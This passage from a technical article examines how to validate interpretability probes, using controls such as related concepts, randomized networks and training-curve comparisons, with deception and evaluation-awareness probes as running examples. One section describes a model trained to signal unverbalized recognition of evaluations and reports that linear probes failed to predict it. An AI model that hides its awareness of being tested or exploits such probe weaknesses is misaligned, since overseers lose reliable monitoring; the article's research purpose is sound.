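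Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds of prompt learned the underlying concept. This is less certain, because its test prompts came from the same collections as its training prompts. All of the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognize the collections. It classified all of the MuTual prompts as evaluation, although they are opening lines of dialogues and contain little that would reveal a test. Neither probe flagged any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections written for safety testing. Devbunova reports that the probes from 2025 consistently flagged safety benchmarks, so probes that supposedly measure the same concept classify similar prompts differently.

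Leaving entire collections out of training would be a stronger test. The results also come from one model and one random seed. They are strong evidence that the standard training data confound format with context, but much weaker evidence that mixing the formats solves the problem.

### Closely related concepts

Some alternatives to the target concept are closely related concepts rather than surface cues. A deception probe, for example, might respond to any false statement, to fiction or to secrecy. The earlier rank test excluded related concepts because they can rise along with the target. They are the hardest and most useful references for the claim that a probe detects deception in particular.

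A researcher can run honest mistakes, short stories and kept secrets through the deception probe and compare their scores with those of lies. If honest mistakes score as high as lies, the probe detects falsehood rather than the intention to deceive. The same comparison works for changes over training. Suppose that deception rises by 0.15, honest mistakes by 0.14 and kitchen tools by only 0.02. Deception then rises much more than an unrelated concept, but the result supports little more than the claim that the network's representation of falsehood changed.

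Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used related concepts to judge how similar two vectors were. Their ordinary probes had an average cosine of 0.62 with their object-free probes, which were trained on the ordinary probes' false alarms. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in similar rooms, had a cosine of only 0.44. Squaring these gives 38 and 19 percent of the squared length in common. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary probe because its scores determined which images the object-free probe was trained on, and the two probes shared their negative examples. Both choices built in some similarity, which could be measured by repeating the procedure with random labels.

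Another option is to remove the related concept's direction from the target concept's vector, as ablation removes a direction from an activation. For a target vector $v$ and a related vector $u$, both of length 1, this leaves $v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$.

When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the direction of the object-free probe from their vector for cars, roads and vegetation became much less prominent in its visualizations. But two vectors at a right angle can still produce correlated scores. The covariance between a text's scores along $v'$ and $u$ is $v'^\top \Sigma u$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and this can differ from zero even if $v' \cdot u = 0$. To remove the correlation as well, researchers can work with the scores themselves and subtract $\beta$ times the related score from the original target score:

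$$\beta = \frac{v^\top \Sigma u}{u^\top \Sigma u}$$

Either correction can remove too much. Lies usually involve falsehood, so a deception score without its falsehood component may no longer detect ordinary lies.

### Properties that the task never required

Even a probe that detects exactly the intended property does not show that the network needed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Other networks learned from the same number of ordinary pairs, in which tense varied. Further training sets held the number of the subject or object constant instead. The researchers then probed all the networks with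 sentences in which the property varied. For one recurrent network, these were the accuracies in percent, with 50 as chance:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes found the properties about equally well whether or not the properties could have helped with the task. They could not have done this by memorizing words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not occur in the probe's training data. However, the "constant" training sets probably contained some errors, because the automatic method that selected the sentences agreed with the original labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time.

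Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors used to initialize the networks. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8 percent for the network trained on varied tense and 63.1 percent for the one trained on constant tense. The two scores were still about the same, so the network trained on constant tense had learned some information about tense that its task did not require.

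To avoid the complications of real language, Ravichander and colleagues then trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random positions in half of the strings. Although *c* was irrelevant to the task, a probe could detect its presence well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. The researchers conclude that a successful probe shows only that the network encodes some property correlated with the one under study, which may not be the intended property itself.

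### When a cue is part of the concept

One objection to these controls is that a correlated cue may be part of the model's own version of the concept. People also recognize an exam partly by its layout, and a user's question rewritten with four answer options looks like a test. If so, some of the standard probe's "false positives" in Devbunova's study may correctly reflect the model's concept of a test.

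The best evidence for this comes from Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. They then measured how often the symbol appeared, with and without a statement in the prompt that the conversation was an evaluation. The figures are percentages of answers:

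| Prompts | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2.8 | 51.4 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 |

Without the statement, MMLU's typical test questions almost always triggered the symbol, while the other two benchmarks rarely did. Donnelly and colleagues' training reinforced this pattern, but the original model also showed signs of it. In its reasoning, the original model mentioned that it was answering a test question in 34.5 percent of MMLU cases but only 0.5 percent of HarmBench cases. The plain statement also triggered the symbol, so the symbol does not depend on format alone.

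The reply therefore holds only if changing the cue changes the network's own judgement or behaviour, and the representation also responds to other signs of the concept when the cue is absent. The symbol meets both conditions reasonably well, but this does not validate the probes. Donnelly and colleagues used ten linear probes built on the original model to predict when the symbol would appear, and they did not consistently beat chance.

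The same conditions apply to the other examples. Roads could be part of the network's concept of a car if removing them also made the network itself worse at recognizing cars. In the invented case, researchers could add quotation marks to honest texts and ask the model whether the speaker is lying. If the deception score rises but the model's answers stay the same, the quotation marks more likely reflect a flaw in the training texts than part of the model's concept of deception.

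## Untrained and randomized networks as a baseline

An untrained network can still pass information from its input to a probe. Words like "wonderful" and "terrible" help to predict whether a film review is positive, and even random weights turn different words into different activations that a probe can learn to tell apart. If researchers compare a trained network only with guessing, they credit training with information that was already in the text. A null network has the same architecture as the trained one, but some or all of its weights are random, so its score indicates how much a probe can extract without the network's training. Belinkov lists four studies from 2018 to 2020 that used such networks as a baseline, and reports that probes could decode significant information even from random features.

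### How information survives random weights

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a random matrix $W$ that has an inverse, and that a probe with weights $w$ reads a concept from $x$ through the product $w \cdot x$. After the layer, a probe with weights $(W^{-1})^\top w$ gets exactly the same result:

$$\big((W^{-1})^\top w\big) \cdot (Wx) = w \cdot x$$

An unregularized linear probe can therefore do as well after this layer as before it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which can destroy information. But each transformer block adds its output to its input, so the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, still contribute to every later activation.

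The embeddings don't need training either. If each word gets a random vector of length 1 with 768 entries, the size of BERT-base's activations, any two vectors are nearly at a right angle. For a text with 50 different words, the dot product of the summed word vectors with the vector for "terrible" is about 1 if the text contains that word and about 0 if it does not, with noise of about 0.25 from the other words. A linear probe can thus recover roughly which words a text contains, and that is often enough to guess whether a review is positive.

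### What each null network tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends several kinds of null for interpretability research. Each asks something different, and a linear probe cannot answer all of them:

| Null | What stays the same | Question | Can a linear probe's score change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights randomized | architecture and input texts | Does training add to what these supply? | Yes |
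| Blocks randomized, embeddings kept | the trained embeddings | Do the trained blocks add to what the embeddings hold? | Yes, after the embeddings |
| One block randomized | all other weights | How much depends on this block? | Yes, from this block onward |
| Activations rotated | all lengths and angles | Does the result depend on individual neurons? | No |
| Partly trained checkpoint | what the network had learned by then | Did later training add anything? | Yes |

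Rotation multiplies every activation $h$ by the same random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns the space without stretching it. A linear probe can undo this by rotating its weights too, since $(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$. A penalty on the squared length of the weights doesn't change this, because $Qw$ is as long as $w$. Apart from numerical error, the probe gets the same score on every rotated copy as on the original, so the rank test gives a p-value of 1 however well the network represents the concept. Researchers who treated this as a failed test would reject every finding from linear probes.

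Rotating the activations can change the result if the probe penalizes the absolute values of its weights, or if the researchers rescale each dimension before fitting a penalized probe, because both steps depend on the individual axes. Rotation is a useful null for claims about single neurons, which also depend on the axes. If a researcher applies a random rotation $Q$ to each activation $h$ but keeps the original concept vector $v$, the cosine of $Qh$ with $v$ equals the cosine of $h$ with $Q^\top v$. Since $Q^\top v$ is a random direction, this version of the null is equivalent to the random-direction baseline.

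Randomizing one block leaves earlier layers unchanged but gives later blocks activations unlike any they received in training. A drop in the later blocks' scores may therefore reflect this disruption as well as the loss of what the randomized block contributed. For partly trained checkpoints, a single training run supplies only one network per training step, so getting a spread of null scores for comparison requires many trained copies.

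### The dead salmon experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper reproduces this effect with an untrained BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. At various layers, some of the main directions of variation correlated with sentiment at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these correlations, but it does not help when a score is far above chance and no higher than a random network's.

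For such cases, the paper calculates the p-value as in the rank test for unrelated concepts, with null networks in place of the reference concepts. The researcher can generate as many null networks as needed, so this test does not depend on how well a list of concepts matches the target. The original model does not need retraining. The paper's three experiments each used 100 null networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0099.

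In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from BERT's activations, averaged over tokens. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 copies with random weights. At a threshold of 0.05, this means for each layer, at least five of the random copies did as well as the trained network or better. The trained network's lead did trend clearly upward in the later layers.

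The small dataset may be part of the reason. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe had only 900 training sentences for 768 dimensions, so it could largely memorize them and fail to use much of what the trained network offers. The experiment would be more convincing with a learning curve that repeats the comparison at 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 sentences.

The second experiment involved predicting the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work, and only these layers had significantly higher accuracy than the random networks. Even there, the effect was much smaller relative to the random networks than relative to a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

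The paper cautions against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already linearly available in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the null networks have it too. The test measures the increment, which is the trained network's score minus the null networks' score. An increment near zero means that the probe found no more in the trained network than in the random ones, though both may contain a great deal of the information. The paper suggests contrasting parts of speech with a property that a linear probe cannot read from the tokens themselves.

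Random networks do not always do so well on parts of speech. In the prompting study by Li, Cotterell and Sachan, a linear probe was less than half as accurate on the reset GPT-2 as on the trained one. The two studies used different models and probing set-ups, and nobody has shown which difference matters. A null network's score from one study is therefore a poor substitute for testing a null network in another.

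The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. This time, the 100 null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. The embeddings alone reached about 0.45, perhaps because parts of names, such as "ville" or "San", are more common in some regions than in others. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered the score to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the null.

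The lead of 25 standard deviations is measured against the scatter among the random networks. If they all score nearly the same, even a small lead in $R^2$ spans many standard deviations. The result is therefore good evidence that the trained blocks add some information about geography, but weak evidence that they add much. The size of the lead also depends on which weights are randomized. This null keeps the trained embeddings, so their score of 0.45 may include learned geography that is counted as part of the baseline. If the baseline were a fully randomized network, that learning would count toward the increment.

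### Objections to testing explanations this way

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from these and other cases that researchers should treat any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They should report its uncertainty, test it against nulls, and check whether the data favour it over rival explanations.

The paper argues that many of the improvements in method so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. This is its reply to those who expect better methods to make the statistics unnecessary. The paper does not dispute the view that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it, but it points out that people who hold this view also need evidence that singles out the right algorithm.

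Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. The paper partly supports this, but gives an example where simplicity doesn't determine which explanation to choose. A tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that uses only A and one that uses only B are equally simple and both predict every output correctly, but each leaves out half of the network. An intervention can expose the error. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0.

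Another view is that explanations are descriptive statistics and make no causal claims. According to the paper, this suits observations such as probe accuracy, but not the claim that a component carries out a particular step. Finally, some engineers object that an explanation should be judged by its usefulness. But according to the paper, a benchmark of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it lacks a null or an estimate of uncertainty. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of what people understand from an explanation.

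The engineers' objection is partly right for probes. If a probe only has to detect deceptive messages, it does not matter whether the information comes from learned computation or directly from the words, as long as the probe works on new messages. A comparison with a simple text classifier is then more useful than a null network, because it would show whether the detector needs the activations at all. Claims about what the network *learned* still require a null network.

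### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers train probes on labelled examples of a concept, but they can use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers typically have a language model write a description from the texts that activate it most. They then test whether a language model can use the description to tell which tokens activate the latent. A high score supposedly means the latent is interpretable.

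In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the checkpoints from before the first training step, and models whose weight matrices they had redrawn at random, each with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. One version of the redrawn models kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so "dog" had a different embedding each time it appeared.

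In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. Since the control had all of its trained blocks and the randomized networks had none, these scores seem to depend more on whether a word always has the same embedding than on what the blocks have learned. In the smallest model, the randomized networks scored relatively low, but their gap with the trained networks narrowed as the models grew.

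The latents themselves were different. Those from randomized networks tended to respond to single words, such as "small" or "tasks", which are easy to describe. One latent from the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is zero if a latent responds to only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. In the trained networks, it increased from layer to layer. In the randomized ones, it tended to be lower and did not show this increase. High entropy alone does not make a latent abstract, since the control had high entropy throughout and its latents were hard to describe. But in the trained network, some latents combined high entropy with a good description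 score.

On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more than the checkpoints from before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing the weights preserved their trained size, which can differ greatly from their size before training. A study that uses only the untrained checkpoint as a baseline may therefore mistake the effects of larger weights for learned structure.

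Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. Text may already have only a few features active at a time, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the features and is mostly zeros, a random matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same few active features along different directions. Random layers may also make their inputs sparser. In toy experiments, a small random network produced fairly sparse outputs even from Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues do not determine which explanation matters more.

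Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to average scores and do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They tested only one family of models, mostly on one kind of text. They mention earlier work on chess, in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may be less rare in the data than the concepts behind particular words are in language.

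*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and again found that description scores could be high on a randomly initialized network. But autoencoders trained on that network with different seeds did not learn the same features. Recurrence across seeds can therefore reveal a difference between trained and random networks that description scores miss.

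Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In the mildest version, each dictionary direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the stricter one, the directions stayed fixed. These are some results for Gemma-2-2B, from different autoencoder designs and settings:

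| Measure | Fully trained | Cosine of at least 0.8 | Fixed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The middle column is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at a right angle to the start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is about 29 times the typical cosine between random directions, so these dictionaries have plenty of room to learn. The autoencoder with fixed directions was clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. But in one setting it scored 0.70 at picking out a concept such as sentiment with a single latent, the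 same as the fully trained version. Some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

### Learning without specificity

In the invented case, the score for deception rose from 0.20 to 0.35. If 100 untrained networks all score around 0.20, the trained network scores higher than all of them, with a p-value of 0.0099. But the scores for kitchen tools, weather and the other reference concepts rose by 0.13 on average, so most of them would probably pass the same test. Each result would correctly show that training made a concept easier to read from the activations, but not that training did anything special for that concept.

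A trained network can outperform a null network even when the input has no content, as happened with pure noise in the study of image and text representations discussed at the start.

To make a claim specifically about deception, researchers can also run the null networks for every reference concept, subtract each concept's average null score from its trained score, and compare deception's gain with the others. The null scores also help researchers choose the reference concepts. Suppose probes on random networks recognize texts about kitchen tools with 92 percent accuracy, because of words like "spatula", and deceptive texts with 60 percent. If training the network raises these figures to 97 and 70 percent, deception gains twice as many points, but kitchen tools had only 8 points left to gain. Concepts that also start near 60 percent would make a fairer comparison.

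## Comparing curves over training

A null network shows how much a score rose over training, and checkpoints show when it rose. Most scores climb during training, so it is easy to find a curve that seems to match the model's behaviour. Researchers still often treat the timing as evidence, for example when the score for deception climbs shortly before a model starts to lie more.

### Why training curves correlate

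Suppose two unrelated scores both rise linearly from 0.2 to 0.5 over 19 checkpoints, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.03. The trend contributes a variance of 0.0083 to each curve and the noise contributes 0.0009, so the expected correlation is about 0.0083/0.0092, or 0.90. Without the noise it would be 1. Any two curves that rise at every checkpoint have a rank correlation of 1, whatever their shapes. A standard significance test would give such a correlation a very small p-value, but it treats the 19 checkpoints as independent observations, even though each one developed from the one before.

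Researchers can remove a steady trend by correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead of the scores. In this example, the expected correlation then falls to zero, but it would stay high if all scores rose fastest in the same phase of training. Reference concepts can reveal this problem. If the score for kitchen tools tracks the model's lying as closely as the score for deception does, the correlation is no evidence that the model's representation of deception has anything to do with the lying.

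### Excess change

To compare a target concept with $B$ reference concepts over training, we subtract the references' average change from the target's change:

$$E(t) = \big[S_{\text{target}}(t) - S_{\text{target}}(0)\big] - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[S_b(t) - S_b(0)\big]$$

$S(t)$ is the alignment score at training step $t$, and $E(t)$ is the excess change. In the invented case, $E(t)$ is 0.15 − 0.13, or 0.02. Economists call this calculation "difference-in-differences". Its main assumption, called "parallel trends", is that the score for deception would have changed by the same amount as the average reference score if nothing specific to deception had happened.

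The earlier equation for the parts of a score shows what this requires. Leaving out noise and the contributions of the probe and the data, the excess change is

$$E(t) = \Delta a_{\text{target}} - \overline{\Delta a} + (\lambda_{\text{target}} - \bar\lambda)\,\Delta g(t)$$

where $\Delta$ means the change since step 0 and bars mean averages over the references. The generic change $\Delta g$ cancels only if deception responds to it as strongly as the average reference. If it responds 15 percent more strongly, and the references' rise is entirely generic, then the generic change alone raises its score by 0.13 × 1.15, or 0.15. That would account for the whole rise, including the 0.02.

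Researchers can check the assumption by looking at training that should have no effect specific to deception. For a study of fine-tuning on deceptive dialogues, they could also fine-tune the same model on an equal number of harmless dialogues. If deception outpaces the references there too, they should subtract that lead from the first result.

When two concepts start at different accuracies, the sign of the excess change can depend on the scale. In the earlier example with null networks, deception gained 5 points more than kitchen tools (60 to 70 percent, against 92 to 97). In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no ceiling, kitchen tools gained 1.03 and deception only 0.44. Neither scale is the correct one. If both concepts start at the same accuracy, no increasing scale can change which one gains more. This is a good reason to prefer references that start near the target over a transformation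 of the scale.

Concepts can also rise by the same amount at different times. If deception rises from 0.2 to 0.5 between steps 128 and 512, and the references make the same rise between steps 512 and 2,000, the excess change climbs to 0.3 by step 512 and returns to zero by step 2,000. A plot that stopped at step 512 would make it look as if the model had learned more about deception than about the references, when it had only learned about deception sooner.

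The first checkpoint needs especially careful measurement because every later value on the excess curve depends on its score. If chance makes the first score for deception 0.02 too low, every later value is 0.02 too high, an error as large as the result in the invented example.

### Fixed or refitted probes

A researcher can fit a probe once and use it at every checkpoint, or fit a new one each time. This choice can change the shape of the curve. Suppose that training only rotates the activations between two checkpoints, so the concept stays equally easy to read. A linear probe refitted at each checkpoint then has the same accuracy at both, which gives a flat curve. A probe fitted only at the later checkpoint may do no better than guessing at the earlier one, which gives a rising curve, and a probe fitted only at the earlier checkpoint gives a falling curve.

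Concept directions change a lot during pretraining. *Capsule Lens* tracked visual concepts while CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, trained from scratch. It defined each concept's direction as the mean direction of the activations of images that contain the concept. In the last block, the plotted concepts' directions moved by 0.65 to 0.87 in cosine distance between epoch 10 and the end of training (a cosine similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35). A vector from epoch 10 would therefore have been a poor approximation of the concept's direction in the finished model. The comparison starts at epoch 10 because the randomly initialized network had no meaningful directions.

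Fine-tuning can change concept directions much less. In the PPO run described at the start, the cosine between old and new directions was at least 0.967 for every plotted concept. In a third run, on mathematics, the average cosine distance stayed below 0.000007 at every measured layer. A fixed vector therefore seems reasonable for runs like these but unsafe across pretraining.

Each refit adds sampling error, which *Capsule Lens* measured by computing a concept's direction twice from separate sets of images in the same network. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.014 with 50 images per set and 0.007 with 100. The drift in the PPO run was 0.018 to 0.033, so sampling error could have made up much of it if each checkpoint had used new images. Using the same examples at every checkpoint cancels most of this error. The mathematics run presumably did this, because new examples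 would almost certainly have produced a drift larger than 0.000007.

The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint also cannot show whether a concept's direction has changed, because the curve stays flat if the direction rotates but remains equally easy to find. The cosine similarity between probe vectors from neighbouring checkpoints does show this change. The reference concepts need the same measurement, since a generic rotation would change their directions too.

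### A corrected score over pretraining

Wang and colleagues refitted every probe in their study of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at each of the 19 checkpoints and in every layer. They wanted to know when the training loss "engages" with a concept, meaning when the gradients of the model's prediction error concentrate in the directions that a probe uses to find it. Their uncorrected score is the one from the random-direction baseline, which compares the captured share $\pi = \mathrm{tr}(GP)/\mathrm{tr}(G)$ with the expected $k/d$. From this they subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on a control task:

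$$\mathrm{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{OE}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

OE stands for Optimization Engagement and CE for Concept Energy. Since the real and control probes have the same number of directions, $k/d$ cancels in the subtraction:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{\pi_{\text{control}}}$$

The corrected score therefore depends only on the comparison with random labels. A value of 1 means the real probe's directions capture twice as much of the gradient as the control probe's.

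During the first 32 training steps, the corrected score was positive in 55 percent of all combinations of concept, layer and checkpoint in Pythia-410M and 59 percent in Pythia-1B. About half would be positive by chance. From step 64 onward, the shares were 87 and 90 percent. Wang and colleagues put the dividing line where the share jumped most, which sharpens the contrast. The jump was still large, from 64 to 78 percent between two neighbouring checkpoints in the smaller model and from 67 to 85 percent in the larger one.

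These are the results by concept for Pythia-410M, with medians in bits. The first five concepts are statistics of word pieces, and their probes use a single direction each:

| Concept | Positive, steps 1–32 | Positive, from step 64 | Median, steps 1–32 | Median, from step 64 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 56% | 95% | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Probability given the previous piece | 74% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
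| Association with the previous piece | 71% | 72% | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Probability given the previous two | 31% | 76% | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Added association with the piece two back | 33% | 69% | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | 80% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Grammatical relation | 49% | 91% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Length of grammatical link | 74% | 93% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
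| Depth in the sentence | 78% | 76% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Type of named entity | 26% | 96% | −0.05 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Noun category | 20% | 98% | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Verb category | 69% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The medians for all 12 concepts rise over training. Correcting with random labels cannot remove a rise that real concepts share, so the corrected scores may still include a shared rise. The study had no separate reference concepts, but each of the 12 concepts can be compared with the other 11. Part of speech, for example, rose by 0.31 bits, which is 0.02 more than the average rise of 0.29 for the others.

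The answer changes with the choice of references. Wang and colleagues found that using fewer of a part-of-speech probe's directions generally gave higher corrected scores, so the five single-direction statistics are a poor match for part of speech. The other six concepts rose by an average of 0.17, and part of speech rose by 0.14 more than that. This still isn't unusual, because named-entity type, one of the six, rose more than part of speech, and the rank test gives a p-value of 2/7, or 0.29. Frequency stands out much more. It exceeded the average of the other 11 concepts by 0.75 and ranked first, although with only 12 concepts the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083.

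This calculation is rough because it compares medians over two long phases rather than scores at two checkpoints. A small excess does not mean Pythia failed to learn parts of speech, since it may have learned all 12 concepts separately.

### What the correction changes

The difference between the corrected and uncorrected curves depends on the concept. For frequency, association with the previous piece, part of speech and grammatical relation, the real probe captured more than a random subspace and the control probe captured less, so the correction raises the score. For four others, including named entities, both probes captured more than a random subspace, so the uncorrected score overstates the concept-specific part.

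The remaining four concepts are harder to interpret. Their uncorrected scores stayed around zero or below for much of training, and their corrected scores were mostly positive because the control probes scored even lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected score underestimates these concepts. That is plausible, but a corrected curve can also rise because its baseline fell. The corrected curve alone does not show whether this happened, so the real and control curves need to be checked separately. For the probability given the previous two word pieces, both curves were negative until about step 1,000, and then the real probe's curve rose above zero while the control's did not.

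The strongest argument for the correction comes from the part-of-speech probes mentioned earlier, whose uncorrected scores rose when they had less training data. If a probe's quality changes over training, this effect could produce a curve by itself. The table gives the highest score over training relative to its value with all the data, as the median of three layers of Pythia-410M:

| Share of training data | Accuracy | Uncorrected peak | Corrected peak |
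|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 1.73 | 1.14 |
| 1/16 | 0.77 | 2.59 | 0.98 |
| 1/64 | 0.72 | 3.07 | 1.06 |

The corrected score hardly changed as the probe got worse, probably because scarce data affects the real and control probes similarly and much of the error cancels. The correction also preserved the shape of the curve better. With 1/64 of the data, the rank correlation with the full-data curve was 0.88 for the corrected score and 0.55 for the uncorrected one. Agreement was weaker at individual layers, where corrected peaks ranged from 0.71 to 1.27 times the full-data value in that condition. Nobody has repeated the test for the other 11 concepts.

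### Which curve moves first

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the gradients concentrate on a concept before the concept becomes easier to read. They measured readability by selectivity and timed its rise by the pair of neighbouring checkpoints between which it increased fastest per unit of log training time. They timed the concentration of gradients by the first clear peak in the corrected score. A peak counted as clear if it rose above the dips on both sides by at least a quarter of the curve's range, or above one dip by three quarters of the range and above the other by at least 5 percent. They averaged the times over layers, giving more weight to layers with high corrected scores, and counted two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

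By this definition, the gradient event came first for almost every concept. Two other definitions of the event give a weaker result. The entries are the numbers of concepts for which the gradient event came earlier, at the same time or later:

| Gradient event | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11/1/0 | 9/2/1 |
| Highest value | 8/2/2 | 7/3/2 |
| Half of the area under the positive part of the curve | 4/5/3 | 4/5/3 |

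The count for single layers changes even more. In Pythia-410M, the gradient event came later in 28 of 288 layer curves by the first definition and in 139 by the third.

The first definition is biased toward early times because about 45 percent of the layer curves had more than one peak. If $n$ peaks and one unrelated event fall in random order, the first peak precedes the event with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 for one peak and 3/4 for three. The third definition is biased toward late times because a score that rises and then stays high reaches half of its area long after the rise. The 4/5/3 result is therefore not a neutral correction of 11/1/0.

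Concepts whose curves have only one peak avoid most of this ambiguity, but the order of the peak and the fastest rise in selectivity differs between them. Part of speech had one peak in every layer of both models, and in Pythia-1B that peak came after the fastest rise in 13 of 16 layers. Association with the previous word piece had one peak in 79 percent of the layers of Pythia-410M, and its first peak came before the fastest rise in 20 of 24 layers. The order seems to be real for some concepts, but the data don't support a general rule.

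Both curves come from the same probe, so an error in the probe could also move them together. Wang and colleagues tested this for part of speech by training probes on two separate halves of the sentences and taking one event from each half. The events coincided, as they had with all the data.

References also matter when comparing the timing of probe results with behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, selectivity rose fastest around step 297 and the corrected score first peaked around step 357, while the model's accuracy on a separate grammar test rose fastest around step 1,414. This order alone does not show that changes inside the model prepared the change in its behaviour, because part of speech, named entities, noun categories and three other concepts also had clear peaks between about steps 256 and 1,000 in the same model. The peak for named entities, for example, also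 came before the improvement in agreement but presumably did not cause it.

### Drift during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies can use the original model as a starting point, because it already represents the concepts. The three runs in *Capsule Lens* compared concepts of the same kind with each other rather than with separate reference concepts. Two runs used about 1,000 visual concepts, and the third used 18 mathematical ones.

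In the CLIP run, every concept drifted a lot. Total drift over five blocks was 2.88 to 2.92 for the 20 concepts that moved most and 2.36 to 2.46 for the 20 that moved least. "Zebra" was among the concepts with the most drift in the last block, but someone who studied only "zebra" would have thought the movement was specific to that concept, when nearly all concepts shared it.

The PPO run trained Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to answer questions about images. Drift was much smaller and occurred almost entirely in the last measured layer. All the plotted concepts moved by a similar amount in that layer, even those whose activations became more or less spread out. Part of this similarity may come from the method, because directions built only from positive examples all turn when the activations' shared mean turns.

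The mathematics run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, on 500 school problems. *Capsule Lens* reports a concept-specific change in this run, measured by a concept's span, the largest cosine distance between any of its examples and its mean direction. For the word group "minute", the span in the last measured layer shrank from 0.711 to 0.594. Only 7 of the 18 concepts changed by more than 0.005 in that layer, and the other units of time, which are the strictest comparisons, changed much less than "minute".

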